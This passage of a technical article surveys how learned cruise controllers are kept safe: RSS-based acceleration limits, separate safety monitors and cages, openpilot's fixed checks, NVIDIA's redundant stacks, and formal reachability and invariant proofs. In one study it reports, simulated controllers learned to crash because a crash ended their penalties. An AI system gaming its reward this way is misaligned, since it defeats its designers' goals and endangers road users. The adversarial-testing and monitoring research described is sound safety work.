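The jerk weight alone removes most of the jerk and adds only 0.08 s to the error. Brosowsky considers weights of 6 and 14 the best compromise, but a carmaker might prefer 0 and 14, which reduce the error by a third but make the ride slightly rougher.

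With weights of 12.5 and 14, the error is larger than the 2 s target. A car that follows too closely can be at most 2 s off, so this error must come largely from gaps far too long. The limiter prevents a collision, but it can't make the car keep up with traffic.

Training the unlimited networks for comfort made them less safe. They crashed in over 60% of drives early in training and in roughly 10% at the end. When Brosowsky removed the comfort terms, the crash rate quickly fell almost to zero, but the networks still crashed occasionally. With a hard limit, training only has to balance comfort and accuracy.

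### Rewards that make crashing pay

A badly chosen reward can encourage crashes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes five successive versions of a cruise controller meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The first reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, because a crash ended both the drive and the penalties.

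The second version added a bonus for every step and a penalty for gaps outside a permitted range, but the crashes continued. The crashes stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel used by the 24 vehicles behind as well, looked further ahead, and gave the network the lead vehicle's recent speeds.

The same incentive may have contributed to the crashes of Brosowsky's unlimited networks, since a crash also ends the comfort costs. So 7% is not a fixed failure rate for unlimited networks, and a better reward might have lowered it a great deal, though it would not have guaranteed safety. According to *Enforcing state-dependent action bounds on reinforcement learning policies*, constrained training in general only comes close to satisfying its constraints, but a controller can satisfy upper and lower bounds on its action exactly.

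Others have found the same contrast in cruise control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) started from a simple controller with a 2.5 s time gap and trained it with and without a supervisor that corrects unsafe commands. With the supervisor, the car never violated its constraints. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, applied the idea to commercial vehicles, whose inertia matters more. Their network learns which gears and torque save fuel, while a filter based on control barrier functions keeps the vehicle within a collision-free set of states.

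### What zero crashes confirms

Across all variations in settings, Brosowsky tested 96 limited networks in 9,600 drives, up to 800 hours in total, without a crash. The RSS calculation predicts this result. The controller received exact distances and speeds, and the simulated brakes had a fixed lag that fits within the assumed response time. Every drive began, and every new lead vehicle appeared, beyond the RSS minimum distance. Under these conditions, a crash is impossible whatever the network outputs, as long as the lead vehicle brakes no harder than 8 m/s².

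*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows the same effect with an undertrained driving policy. On its own, the policy hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times in four traffic scenarios, but it never hit the boundary when a safety filter was added.

The lack of crashes is still a useful check on the software and the derivation, because even one crash would have revealed a mistake in one of them. It does not show how well the limiter works when the radar makes an error or a car cuts in too close.

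A limiter's effect can depend heavily on starting conditions. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) tested a filter that uses a short look-ahead to correct a learned steering policy. In ordinary tests, the filter barely changed the tracking error, which was 0.386 m with it and 0.387 m without it. When the simulated vehicle started up to 4.2 m from its path, the filter intervened often, but the vehicle still sometimes left the permitted corridor. Unlike Brosowsky's limit, this filter has no formal guarantee, but both kinds of limiter need enough room to correct the vehicle's motion.

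The lead vehicle's behaviour also matters. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) analyses a learned cruise controller behind a car that never changes speed, which is a much easier case than sudden full braking.

A simple hand-designed equation with clipping would also have had no crashes. The comparison didn't include one, so nobody can tell whether it would have followed the vehicle ahead just as accurately.

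### Limits added after training

Brosowsky's limited networks trained and drove with the same limit and the same simulated car. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added filters to twelve finished controllers and changed the car. Eleven had learned from previously collected data, and the twelfth was a conventional car-following equation. In the hardest condition, the car weighed 1,800 kg instead of 1,500, drove on a 3° slope and had a maximum braking force of 4,500 N instead of 6,000.

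Each filter went through 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 s behind a braking or stop-and-go lead vehicle. A drive passed only if the gap never fell below 3 m plus 1.5 s times the car's speed. At 30 m/s this limit is 48 m, well above Brosowsky's RSS minimum of 30 m for two cars at that speed, so a failed drive was not necessarily dangerous.

- A filter with a single model of the car passed 74.4% of the drives.
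- An adaptive filter, which uses recent prediction errors to select models and set an extra margin, passed 94.3%.
- A robust filter, which permits only commands that are safe under all eight models of the car, passed 99.0%.

No filter allowed a collision. The adaptive filter also changed the command less often than the single-model filter, in 6.6% of steps against 8.1%.

Some drives failed by only centimetres. In a separate comparison, an extra margin of about 9 cm increased the number of passes from 1,993 to 2,102. Adapting the margin while driving was less clearly useful. In another test, 162 of 180 drives passed with a well-chosen fixed margin and 158 with the adaptive filter, a difference too small to favour either.

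The robust filter did best because its set of models covered the changes to the car reasonably well. Like Brosowsky's limiter, all the filters received exact measurements from the simulator.

Learned limits provide less assurance of safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested two filters on a simulated car in a standard set of safety tasks. One relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, and it greatly reduced violations in training but had no formal guarantee. The other, which simulated ahead to check that the car could still stop, was provably valid.

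A limit can also be learned from real driving data. For *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), five professional drivers performed more than 300 extreme avoidance manoeuvres, and an algorithm used the recordings to estimate which states were still safe. The recordings show how a real car responds near its handling limits, which Brosowsky's simulator simplifies, but 300 manoeuvres leave many states untested.

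### From recorded traffic to the road

Jang and colleagues trained their controllers in conditions closer to ordinary traffic. The lead vehicle replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville, and simulated human drivers followed the controlled car.

One version set the acceleration directly, between −3 and +1.5 m/s². A failsafe overrode the network and braked at 3 m/s² when the time to collision, calculated with an exaggerated speed for the ego vehicle, fell to 6 s. With both cars at 30 m/s, this happens at a gap of 30 m, the same as Brosowsky's minimum distance, but the response is much weaker. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after about 3.5 s at a closing speed of 62 km/h, even without brake lag. Jang and colleagues call the failsafe a soft constraint and point out that a real car has others.

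In November 2022, the researchers ran a different version on 100 Nissan Rogues on the same motorway. This network chose the speed and gap settings of the car's built-in adaptive cruise control, much as a driver would with the buttons on the steering wheel, instead of setting the acceleration. It did not receive the distance to the lead vehicle, which only the built-in system used. This design allowed the researchers to use many more cars and leave collision avoidance to the manufacturer's software.

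The network's speed setting was also clipped to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. A car averaging 50 mph could therefore request only 35 to 55 mph. This limit was added mainly for comfort, after feedback from drivers.

In simulation, the controller improved fuel economy by about 9% in a congested scenario. On the road, speeds varied less close behind the controlled cars than further back, which suggests that those cars smoothed the traffic, but nobody can know how the same traffic would have moved without them. The comparison also provides little evidence about collision avoidance, because the network never had direct control of the brakes.

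The field test exposed faults that a simulator can easily miss. On the first day, the speed setting in some test cars defaulted to 59 mph when they stopped completely. Later in the week, the software misidentified eastbound stretches as westbound, and the server that supplied target speeds failed for about ten minutes. When a lead vehicle is in view, the built-in cruise control still keeps its distance even if the speed setting is wrong. A network that sets the acceleration itself would need its own limiter to catch such a fault.

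## Enforcing the limit in a separate monitor

Engineers can enforce the safe interval in a separate program, called a monitor, checker or safety cage, instead of building it into the network. The program checks the network's demanded acceleration before it reaches the drivetrain and brakes, then accepts, limits or replaces it. The network can be as complicated as its designers like, because the monitor sets the final command.

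### One control cycle

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m apart, and the network wrongly demands +1 m/s². In each control cycle of 0.1 s, the monitor goes through five steps:

1. It reads the distance and speeds, and checks that the measurements are recent and physically possible.
2. It calculates the safe interval, here −3.5 to −0.60 m/s².
3. It compares the network's demand with both bounds and finds that +1 is above c_max.
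4. It sends −0.60 m/s² to the lower-level controller. If the network's demand is late or isn't a valid number, the monitor switches to a fallback.
5. It records the measurements, the bounds and both commands.

Instead of clipping the command in step 4, the monitor could hand the car to a simple backup controller for a while. The choice matters when a fault persists. If the network is stuck at +3 m/s² behind a lead vehicle doing a steady 30 m/s, clipping holds the car at a gap of 48 m, where c_max is zero. This prevents a crash but keeps the car at the edge of the permitted range. A backup controller would restore the 2 s time gap.

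If the network's output is instead stuck at −3.5 m/s², it stays within the safe interval, so clipping doesn't change it and the car brakes to a standstill on the motorway in under 9 s. To catch this, the monitor needs another rule, such as a limit on how long the car may brake with no vehicle nearby.

### How a monitor differs from a guard layer

A guard layer and a monitor can send the same command to the brakes, but a hardware fault affects them differently. The guard layer's result is stored in the memory of the computer that runs the network, where one flipped bit can turn −3 into +3 m/s². The proof that the output lies in the safe interval doesn't cover later changes to it, but a monitor on another processor would catch the error.

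A monitor also reduces the amount of code that has to be developed to the strictest standard. A guard layer is only a few lines long, but its result depends on the software that runs the network, the graphics processor's driver and the operating system. If the car relies on the guard layer for safety, engineers have to develop all of this to the required integrity level or show that it can't corrupt the result. With a monitor, they can concentrate on calculating the bounds, the comparison and the small computer that runs both.

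Unlike the guard layer, a monitor added to a trained network does not affect what the network learns, and it may have to correct the network's output often.

A car can have both a guard layer and a separate monitor. If they use the same bounds and measurements, the monitor should never have to correct a working guard layer's output by more than a rounding error, so any larger correction is a sign of a fault.

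### Splitting a requirement between two components

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between components, which is called ASIL decomposition. Each component must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the components must be sufficiently independent. Engineers can then develop one or both to a lower level. They may split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. They may split an ASIL C requirement into B and A, or C and ordinary quality management.

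In the earlier example without a supervising driver, the requirement to prevent too little braking was rated ASIL C. Splitting it into B and A would still require developing the network to at least ASIL A, which is difficult because learned weights are hard to specify and review. The practical choice is to develop the network under ordinary quality management and assign the full ASIL C to the monitor. The target rates for random hardware failures stay the same after the split and apply to the two components together.

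Independence matters because it makes a combined failure much less likely. Suppose that in any given hour the network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous output, and the monitor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being broken. If these failures are independent, they coincide in about one hour in a billion. Now suppose both components use the same radar, which greatly overestimates the gap in one hour in a million. The network then accelerates the vehicle and the monitor allows it, so the combined failure is about a thousand times as likely as before.

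If the monitor shares a processor with the network, a fault in the network's software can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time, and a power failure stops both. Engineers can separate the programs with memory protection and guaranteed time slots, and add a watchdog, a circuit that reacts when the monitor stops reporting. A second chip with its own power supply gives stronger separation. Neither approach protects against a wrong distance from a shared sensor or a mistake in a shared calculation of c_max.

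The network also can't compensate for the monitor's mistakes, such as braking hard on an empty road. This hazard was ASIL C in the earlier example, even with a supervising driver, so the monitor has to meet that requirement alone.

### The precedent in engine control

Carmakers faced a similar problem when electronic throttles replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. A software fault could now make a car accelerate by itself. A working group of German manufacturers agreed on a common solution, known as the E-Gas monitoring concept, which has three levels:

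- Level 1 is the normal engine control software, which turns the driver's request into throttle, fuel and ignition commands.
- Level 2 separately calculates how much torque is permitted, mainly from the pedal position, and estimates how much the engine is producing. If the actual torque exceeds the permitted torque, it triggers a response such as cutting the fuel.
- Level 3 checks the processor. A separate chip keeps sending it test questions, and shuts off the engine's power if the answers are wrong or late.

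Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, which is largely why Level 3 exists. The pedal has two position sensors, so a single broken sensor doesn't give both levels a false reading.

A monitor for vehicle following can copy this structure, but its task is harder. The permitted torque depends on the driver's pedal input, which the car can measure directly, whereas c_max depends on another vehicle that the car has to detect. An engine monitor also only has to remove torque, but a following monitor may have to brake hard, which requires working brakes and a correct distance measurement.

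### Two safety cages for a learned controller

In 2019, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues at the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover tested such a monitor on neural networks for vehicle following (*Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*). The networks' output ran from −1 (full brake pedal) to +1 (full accelerator).

One safety cage watches the time gap. The other watches the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Each sets a minimum amount of braking, and the car follows whichever of the two cages and the network brakes hardest. A later paper, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, gives the thresholds as equations, which amount to this:

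| Time gap | Minimum brake pedal | Time to collision | Minimum brake pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 s | None | Above 2.5 s | None |
| 1.6 to 1.0 s | Rises from 20% to 50% | 2.5 to 1.5 s | Rises from 0 to 50% |
| 1.0 to 0.5 s | Rises from 50% to 100% | 1.5 to 1.0 s | Rises from 50% to 100% |
| 0.5 s or less | 100% | 1.0 s or less | 100% |

With both cars at 30 m/s, the time-gap cage starts to act at a gap of 48 m, which is also where Brosowsky's c_max reaches zero. At a gap of 30 m, the cage requires only half the brake pedal, whereas Brosowsky's limit requires full braking.

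Kuutti and colleagues took thresholds from earlier traffic research and tuned them to avoid crashes without intervening needlessly, rather than deriving them from stopping distances. The two approaches differ most when the lead vehicle is much slower. If a car at 30 m/s is 64 m behind a stationary one, roughly the distance it needs to stop under full braking, the cages require only 18% of the brake pedal. The tests did not include this case because the lead vehicle always drove at 17 m/s or more.

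The networks learned to imitate the default driver model in CarMaker, a commercial simulator, from two hours of driving on dry roads with no emergency braking. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 units. The shallow network had one hidden layer of 10 units, and the researchers left it poorly tuned so that the cages would have errors to correct.

Each test simulated 10 hours of driving, split into drives of up to five minutes, on roads ranging from dry to slippery. The lead vehicle changed speed at up to 2 m/s², and about once an hour it braked at 3 to 6 m/s².

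| Controller | Crashes in 10 hours | Smallest time gap | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarMaker's driver model | 0 | 1.05 s | No cages |
| Deep network with cages | 0 | 1.74 s | 0 |
| Shallow network without cages | 6 | 0 s | No cages |
| Shallow network with cages | 0 | 0.78 s | 360 |
| Shallow network, retrained, with cages | 0 | 1.15 s | 198 |

Without the cages, when the lead vehicle braked hard, the shallow network first slowed down, then received inputs unlike any in its training data and accelerated until it crashed. The cages prevented the crash with 360 overrides lasting 14.4 s in total. The researchers then retrained the network, adding the overrides to its training data as examples of correct behaviour.

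The result shows that a few simple rules can correct a gross error, but ten hours contain only about ten emergency stops. A controller that crashed in a quarter of such stops would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing all ten without a crash.

### Learning with the cages on

In the 2021 study, Kuutti and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning with the cages active and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever a network breached them. They then switched the cages off for the tests, which addresses the worry that a network might learn to rely on a monitor's corrections.

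A larger network crashed 30 times in training without the cages and never with them. In the 10-hour test, neither version crashed. The version trained with cages had a larger minimum time gap (1.69 s against 1.53 s) but a smaller minimum distance (13.4 m against 15.3 m), so the test doesn't show which is safer.

A smaller network trained without the cages never learned to drive and crashed in all 120 test drives. The version trained with cages had no crashes even with the cages off, although its time gap fell as low as 0.79 s.

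### A lead vehicle that tries to cause crashes

The deep network from 2019 had driven for 10 hours without a crash or an override. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested it behind a lead vehicle whose own neural network earned more reward as the time gap shrank. The lead vehicle could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 6 m/s², the same limits as in the ordinary test, so a real driver could have made the same maneuvers.

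The researchers trained five adversaries in each of four speed ranges, for 2,500 drives each, and did the same with an older network trained by reinforcement learning.

| Lead vehicle's speed | Crashes per 2,500 drives, imitation | Crashes per 2,500 drives, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

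The imitation network crashed in 19% of drives even at the lead-vehicle speeds it had trained on. It had done better than the other network in the ordinary test, where its smallest time gap was 1.74 s, compared with 1.11 s. In the 17 to 30 m/s range, an adversary needed an average of 563 drives, or up to 47 hours of driving, to cause the first crash, so a 10-hour test could easily miss the weakness.

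The crashes showed that the imitation network mistakenly accelerated to close any time gap above 2 s, even if the lead vehicle was much slower and braking. Some adversaries learned to speed up and slow down repeatedly, wait until the car behind was accelerating hard, and then brake fully.

Kuutti and colleagues don't mention cages in these tests, and they switched them off for similar attacks in 2021, so the studies don't show whether the cages would have worked. The cages' thresholds give some reason to doubt it. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 17 m/s, the time gap is 2 s and the time to collision is 4.6 s. Neither cage requires braking at those values, but the 60 m gap is shorter than the RSS minimum distance of 68 m, so Brosowsky's limit would require full braking.

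### Safety Force Field

The cages limit one number, while Safety Force Field, a monitor from the chip company NVIDIA, checks steering and acceleration together. It assigns every road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space each would pass through while carrying it out, which NVIDIA calls the claimed set. If the claimed sets don't overlap, everyone can still stop without a collision.

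In documentation for an older release of its driving software, NVIDIA describes a sample program that plots the result with steering angle on the horizontal axis and acceleration on the vertical axis. Each green pixel is a safe combination of the two, and each red pixel breaks at least one constraint. A black circle marks the command before the check, and a blue circle marks the command after it. If the black circle is on red, the program corrects the command to a safe one.

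For a car that only controls its speed, all possible commands lie on a vertical line through the picture at the current steering angle. The highest green point on that line corresponds to c_max. The full picture also shows where a change in steering would make an acceleration safe. An acceleration that is red when the car drives straight on may be green a few degrees to the left, where the next lane is free.

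The sample includes a car following a slower vehicle and two vehicles cutting in. Only the ego vehicle corrects its command. An option, off by default, enlarges the claimed sets to allow for uncertain reaction times. As with RSS, the answer depends on what the designers assume other drivers will do.

### Fixed limits in openpilot

openpilot is open-source driver assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a device that owners add to their cars, and it controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. Its safety code runs on a separate microcontroller, called the panda, between the computer with the neural network and the car's own control units. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that none of the system's functional safety depends on the network.

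The panda starts in a silent mode and sends no commands. A variable called "controls_allowed" becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver brakes or cancels. While it is false, the panda blocks control messages to the car.

While it is true, the panda still checks that each command is within fixed limits. The acceleration limits in comma.ai's 2018 requirements are +2 and −3.5 m/s². According to the company's current documentation page, *Safety*, the limits follow the ISO standards for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Under the steering limits, a car at maximum actuation takes 0.9 s to drift 1 m sideways, which is meant to give the driver time to react.

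Such a small program is easy to test thoroughly. According to *opendbc*, the description of the project that contains the safety code, automated tests cover every line and every supported car variant, and other tools check the code against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for safety-critical software. comma.ai also uses mutation testing, which inserts errors into the code to check that the tests detect them. As *openpilot 0.11* explains, the safety checks are threshold comparisons, so the tests can concentrate on values near each threshold. Tests of a neural network can't be narrowed in this way.

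The panda's acceleration limits don't depend on the vehicle ahead. They restrict sudden braking and violent acceleration, but they can't make the car brake. In the earlier example of a car that wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s² behind a truck and hits it at 46 km/h, every command would pass the check. comma.ai reasons that doing nothing is always safe in a Level 2 system because the driver is responsible for braking, but that argument would fail at Level 3.

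In simulations, openpilot has crashed in situations that the panda's checks leave to the driver. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) found that openpilot hit a stationary lead vehicle in almost every run that started at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) or more, and notes that comma.ai doesn't intend openpilot for emergency collision avoidance. Some starting states led to a crash in one run and a safe stop in another. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), openpilot crashed when the lead vehicle braked abruptly on a bend. In other runs, with false camera data, the car crept to within about 2 m of the lead vehicle, stopped detecting it and accelerated into it. These tests used older versions of openpilot, but the gap in the panda's checks doesn't depend on which network controls the car.

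The network's role has since grown. openpilot has a conventional cruise control mode and an "Experimental" mode, in which a network determines the acceleration as well as the steering. For version 0.11, released in 2026, comma.ai trained this network entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network. The system keeps a fallback that uses the detected lead vehicle, but the fallback runs on the main computer rather than in the panda. *openpilot 0.10* announced that learned acceleration would become part of the standard mode in version 1.0.

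### A parallel system in production cars

NVIDIA's current driving software, DRIVE AV, has a more ambitious safety system. According to the company's product page, the software pairs two "stacks", or complete chains of software from sensing to planning. One is an end-to-end neural network, and the other is safety-certified and handles perception and planning. The new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses DRIVE AV for what NVIDIA calls "Level 2++" driving. SAE has no such level, and the driver still has to supervise.

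Kani, writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says that the conventional stack runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A second system with its own detection of the lead vehicle could catch errors that the panda can't, such as the network failing to brake. The benefit depends on how independent the two stacks are, since glare can blind both if they use the same camera.

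Kani also lists outside assessments. NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D, and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UNECE requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme. None of these results measures how often the conventional stack corrects the network or whether it does so in time. The operating system's rating applies to the platform the network runs on, and Euro NCAP scores the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash.

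NVIDIA has announced Halos OS for driverless vehicles. It adds rule-based functions that monitor AI models and keep them within defined limits (trade report, *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis*). In October 2026, Potter found that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's hardware was yet running as a full commercial service (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia for European Self-Driving Push*).

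The product page gives no numerical limits on acceleration, and Kani doesn't explain which stack prevails when the two disagree. Anyone can read openpilot's limits and work out which crashes they would allow, but NVIDIA's descriptions don't contain enough detail for that.

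## Proving that the network and vehicle together stay safe

The proof that a guard layer keeps the demanded acceleration between c_min and c_max concerns only the command. Whether the car avoids a collision also depends on how it responds and on what the lead vehicle does. Researchers have proved three different claims about learned controllers:

| Claim | What the proof has to cover | Usual method |
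|---|---|---|
| Every command is in the permitted range | The network and any limiter | Guard layer, clipping, or a check of the network over whole regions of inputs |
| The car stays safe for a few seconds | The network, the car's motion and the lead vehicle's behaviour | Reachability analysis |
| The car stays safe indefinitely | The same, plus a condition that every control step preserves | An invariant, such as keeping enough distance to stop |

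A command can be within the allowed range and still cause a crash if the range is too wide. For example, openpilot's fixed limits allow a car to accelerate into a truck. A car can also go a few seconds without a collision and then be unable to avoid one. If it drives at a steady 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 160 m away, it doesn't collide in the first 5 s, but by then it is 10 m from the vehicle and can't stop in time.

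### Following every possible state for 5 seconds

A simulation follows one starting state. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of them, for instance every combination of a gap between 59 and 62 m and a speed between 30 and 30.5 m/s. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the set of accelerations that the network can demand in these states.
2. Calculate the set of states that the two vehicles can reach by the next control step.
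3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe region.

If the sets never overlap the unsafe region, the car stays safe whichever state in the original set it starts from, including the infinitely many that nobody has simulated.

The network's nonlinear units make its output hard to calculate. The usual kind, a ReLU, passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a unit's input is positive for some states in the set and negative for others, an exact calculation has to split the set in two and follow both parts. With 100 units, there could in theory be 2¹⁰⁰ parts, although most never occur. The alternative is to enclose the result in a slightly larger, simpler shape, called an over-approximation. This shape contains every state the car can reach, so a proof of safety is still valid. It may also contain states the car can't reach, so an overlap with the unsafe region may be a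 false alarm.

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied their verification tool of the same name to a cruise-control problem that other researchers have since reused. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 ReLU units and issues a command every 0.1 s. The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind the lead vehicle, which suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². For the next 5 s, the gap must not fall below 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego vehicle's speed, which is 52 m at 30 m/s.

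Whether the controller meets the requirement depends on the lead vehicle's initial speed and on how the cars' motion is modeled. Using a linear model without friction, Tran and colleagues proved that the controller meets the requirement if the lead vehicle starts at 27 to 30 m/s, but found violations if it starts at 24 to 27 m/s. When they added a small friction term that grows with the square of the speed, which makes the model nonlinear, they found violations over the entire range from 24 to 30 m/s.

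These violations are real, because NNV reports the system as unsafe only if a simulation breaks the requirement. When the calculated set overlaps the unsafe region, NNV runs simulations from 1,000 random starting states. If none of them breaks the requirement, the result is "unknown". A gap of 51 m at 30 m/s already counts as a violation, so a violation is not necessarily a crash.

The effect of the friction is surprising because the term is so small. At 30 m/s it reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.045 m/s², which shifts its position by roughly half a metre in 5 s. Either the controller had only narrowly met the requirement, or another difference between the models contributed, such as the linear model advancing in steps of 0.1 s while the nonlinear one runs continuously. Tran and colleagues had trained the network on the linear model, and they conclude that a controller trained in simulation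 may fail in a real car because the simulation never matches the car exactly.

The nonlinear model also takes much longer to analyse. Analysing all six 1 m/s speed ranges took 84 s in total with the linear model, but 278 to 372 s per range with the nonlinear one.

### Why the calculated set keeps growing

Over-approximation grows with time, sometimes quickly, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. Suppose the ego vehicle's speed is within 1 m/s of its target, and the controller commands an acceleration of −1 m/s² for every 1 m/s above the target. Each 0.1 s step then removes a tenth of the error, so after 5 s the actual range of possible errors has shrunk from ±1 to ±0.005 m/s.

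Suppose the analysis keeps only the two ranges, −1 to +1 m/s for the error and −1 to +1 m/s² for the acceleration. It no longer includes the fact that a car going too fast is always braking, so it must also allow for a car that is going too fast and accelerating. The error range therefore grows by a tenth at every step instead of shrinking, and after 5 s it is ±117 m/s. The calculation is still correct, since the true error is always within the range, but the range is too wide to prove that the car stays safe.

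NNV tracks how the command depends on the state within a step, but its faster method encloses the result in a box after each step. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) preserves such relationships over several steps. It first replaces each curve in the vehicle model with straight segments just above and below it. For the square of a speed between 20 and 30 m/s, for example, a single line above the curve is up to about 4% too high, while two lines joined at 25 m/s are at most just over 1% too high. Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep this error below 2%.

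A ReLU network also consists of straight pieces, so the network and the vehicle model can be combined into one optimisation problem, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 select the piece that applies. A standard solver can then find the largest and smallest value of each state variable many steps ahead without drawing a box after each step. The problem grows with every step, so OVERT calculates quick one-step boxes at most steps and a precise multi-step result at intervals, for instance at steps 10, 20 and 25.

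On a 25-step pendulum problem, NNV took 483 s, and its sets were too large to prove the required property. OVERT proved it in 99 s. On another mechanical system, NNV was tracking almost 2 million separate sets by the eighth step and did not finish within 12 hours, while OVERT took less than 4 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt NNV to models that advance in steps, so NNV's developers might have got better results with it.

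### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Another way to save time is to analyse a smaller network that behaves almost the same. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), Xiang and Shao replaced a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units by one with two layers of five. To find how far apart the two outputs can be, they joined the networks into one that feeds the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other. Reachability analysis of this combined network gave a maximum difference of 1.02 m/s². They calculated this once, in advance, then widened the small network's output range by that amount to cover the original network's outputs.

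The analysis covered 3 s of driving in steps of 0.01 s. The smaller network cut the computing time from 12.4 s to 1.1 s.

However, the method as printed contains an error. Xiang and Shao widen the range by only half the largest difference in each direction. If the original network outputs 1 m/s² in some state and the small one outputs 0, the widened range is −0.5 to +0.5 m/s², which does not include the original output. The range has to extend by the full difference in each direction. This correction should hardly affect the computing time, but it makes the sets larger. An uncertainty of 1.02 m/s² in the acceleration can change the car's position by up to 4.6 m after 3 s, which could be enough to prevent a proof when the gap is close to its limit.

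Faster computing lets reachability analysis cover a longer period, but a trip has no fixed length, so proving safety for the whole trip requires a different kind of argument.

### A rule that stays true at every step

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that each control step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. The proof of RSS uses this idea: a car that always keeps enough distance to stop will still have enough distance after the next step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it to prove that a particular network is safe. Their method is called VerSAILLE and has three stages:

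1. Engineers write down an abstract control rule that permits many different commands, and prove that any controller obeying it is safe for all time.
2. A technique called ModelPlex turns the rule into a condition on a single command, given the current state.
3. A verification tool checks that the network's command meets this condition in every state that satisfies the invariant.

The proof in stage 1 uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Its formulas can express, for example, that the gap is positive after any number of control steps, each followed by up to 0.1 s of driving. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof. The physics appears only in this stage, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain the network.

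In the cruise-control example, the lead vehicle drives at constant speed. The ego vehicle can brake at up to B, and its controller acts at least every T seconds. Let d be the gap and w the closing speed, the amount by which the ego vehicle is faster. Braking at B removes the closing speed while the gap shrinks by w²/(2B), so the invariant is

d > 0 and d ≥ w²/(2B)

The controller may always brake at B. It may choose another acceleration a if the gap will still be large enough T seconds later:

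d − w·T − ½·a·T² > (w + a·T)² / (2B)

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the car will then need. A further condition excludes cases in which the cars touch during the step and separate again before it ends. (Teuber and colleagues write the formulas with relative speed and acceleration, and the sign of the acceleration differs between their main text and appendix.)

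With B = 7 m/s², T = 0.1 s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car may hold its speed at gaps above 8.14 m. At 8 m it must brake at about 1 m/s² or harder, and at 7.14 m it must brake at the full 7 m/s². The condition is therefore an upper bound on the command, like c_max, but it lets the car delay braking until the last moment.

These distances are short because the proof assumes that the lead vehicle never brakes. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 20 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of 7.1 m, whereas Brosowsky's RSS minimum is 61 m. With both at 30 m/s, the invariant allows any gap above zero, whereas RSS requires 30 m. The proof covers unlimited time, but it does not guarantee safety if the lead vehicle brakes even lightly.

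Teuber and colleagues also set the maximum braking and acceleration to 100, which in m/s² would be about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. The example demonstrates the method but doesn't show that a real following controller is safe.

### What the check found

The verification tool, NCubeV, searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command breaks the condition. Most verification tools accept only linear conditions, but this condition contains squared terms. NCubeV therefore encloses the curves between straight lines, uses an existing tool to find possible counterexamples, and then checks each one exactly. For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the exact check ruled out 1,889 false counterexample regions.

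The remaining counterexamples were real. For about 3% of its inputs, the network chose an unsafe acceleration, and some of these choices led to simulated crashes. Because NCubeV lists every unsafe region, Teuber and colleagues could train the network further on drives that started there. After two rounds, they proved it safe except when the gap is below 8 cm and the speeds are nearly equal. They leave those cases to an emergency brake. The checks of the different networks took 47 seconds to 5 minutes.

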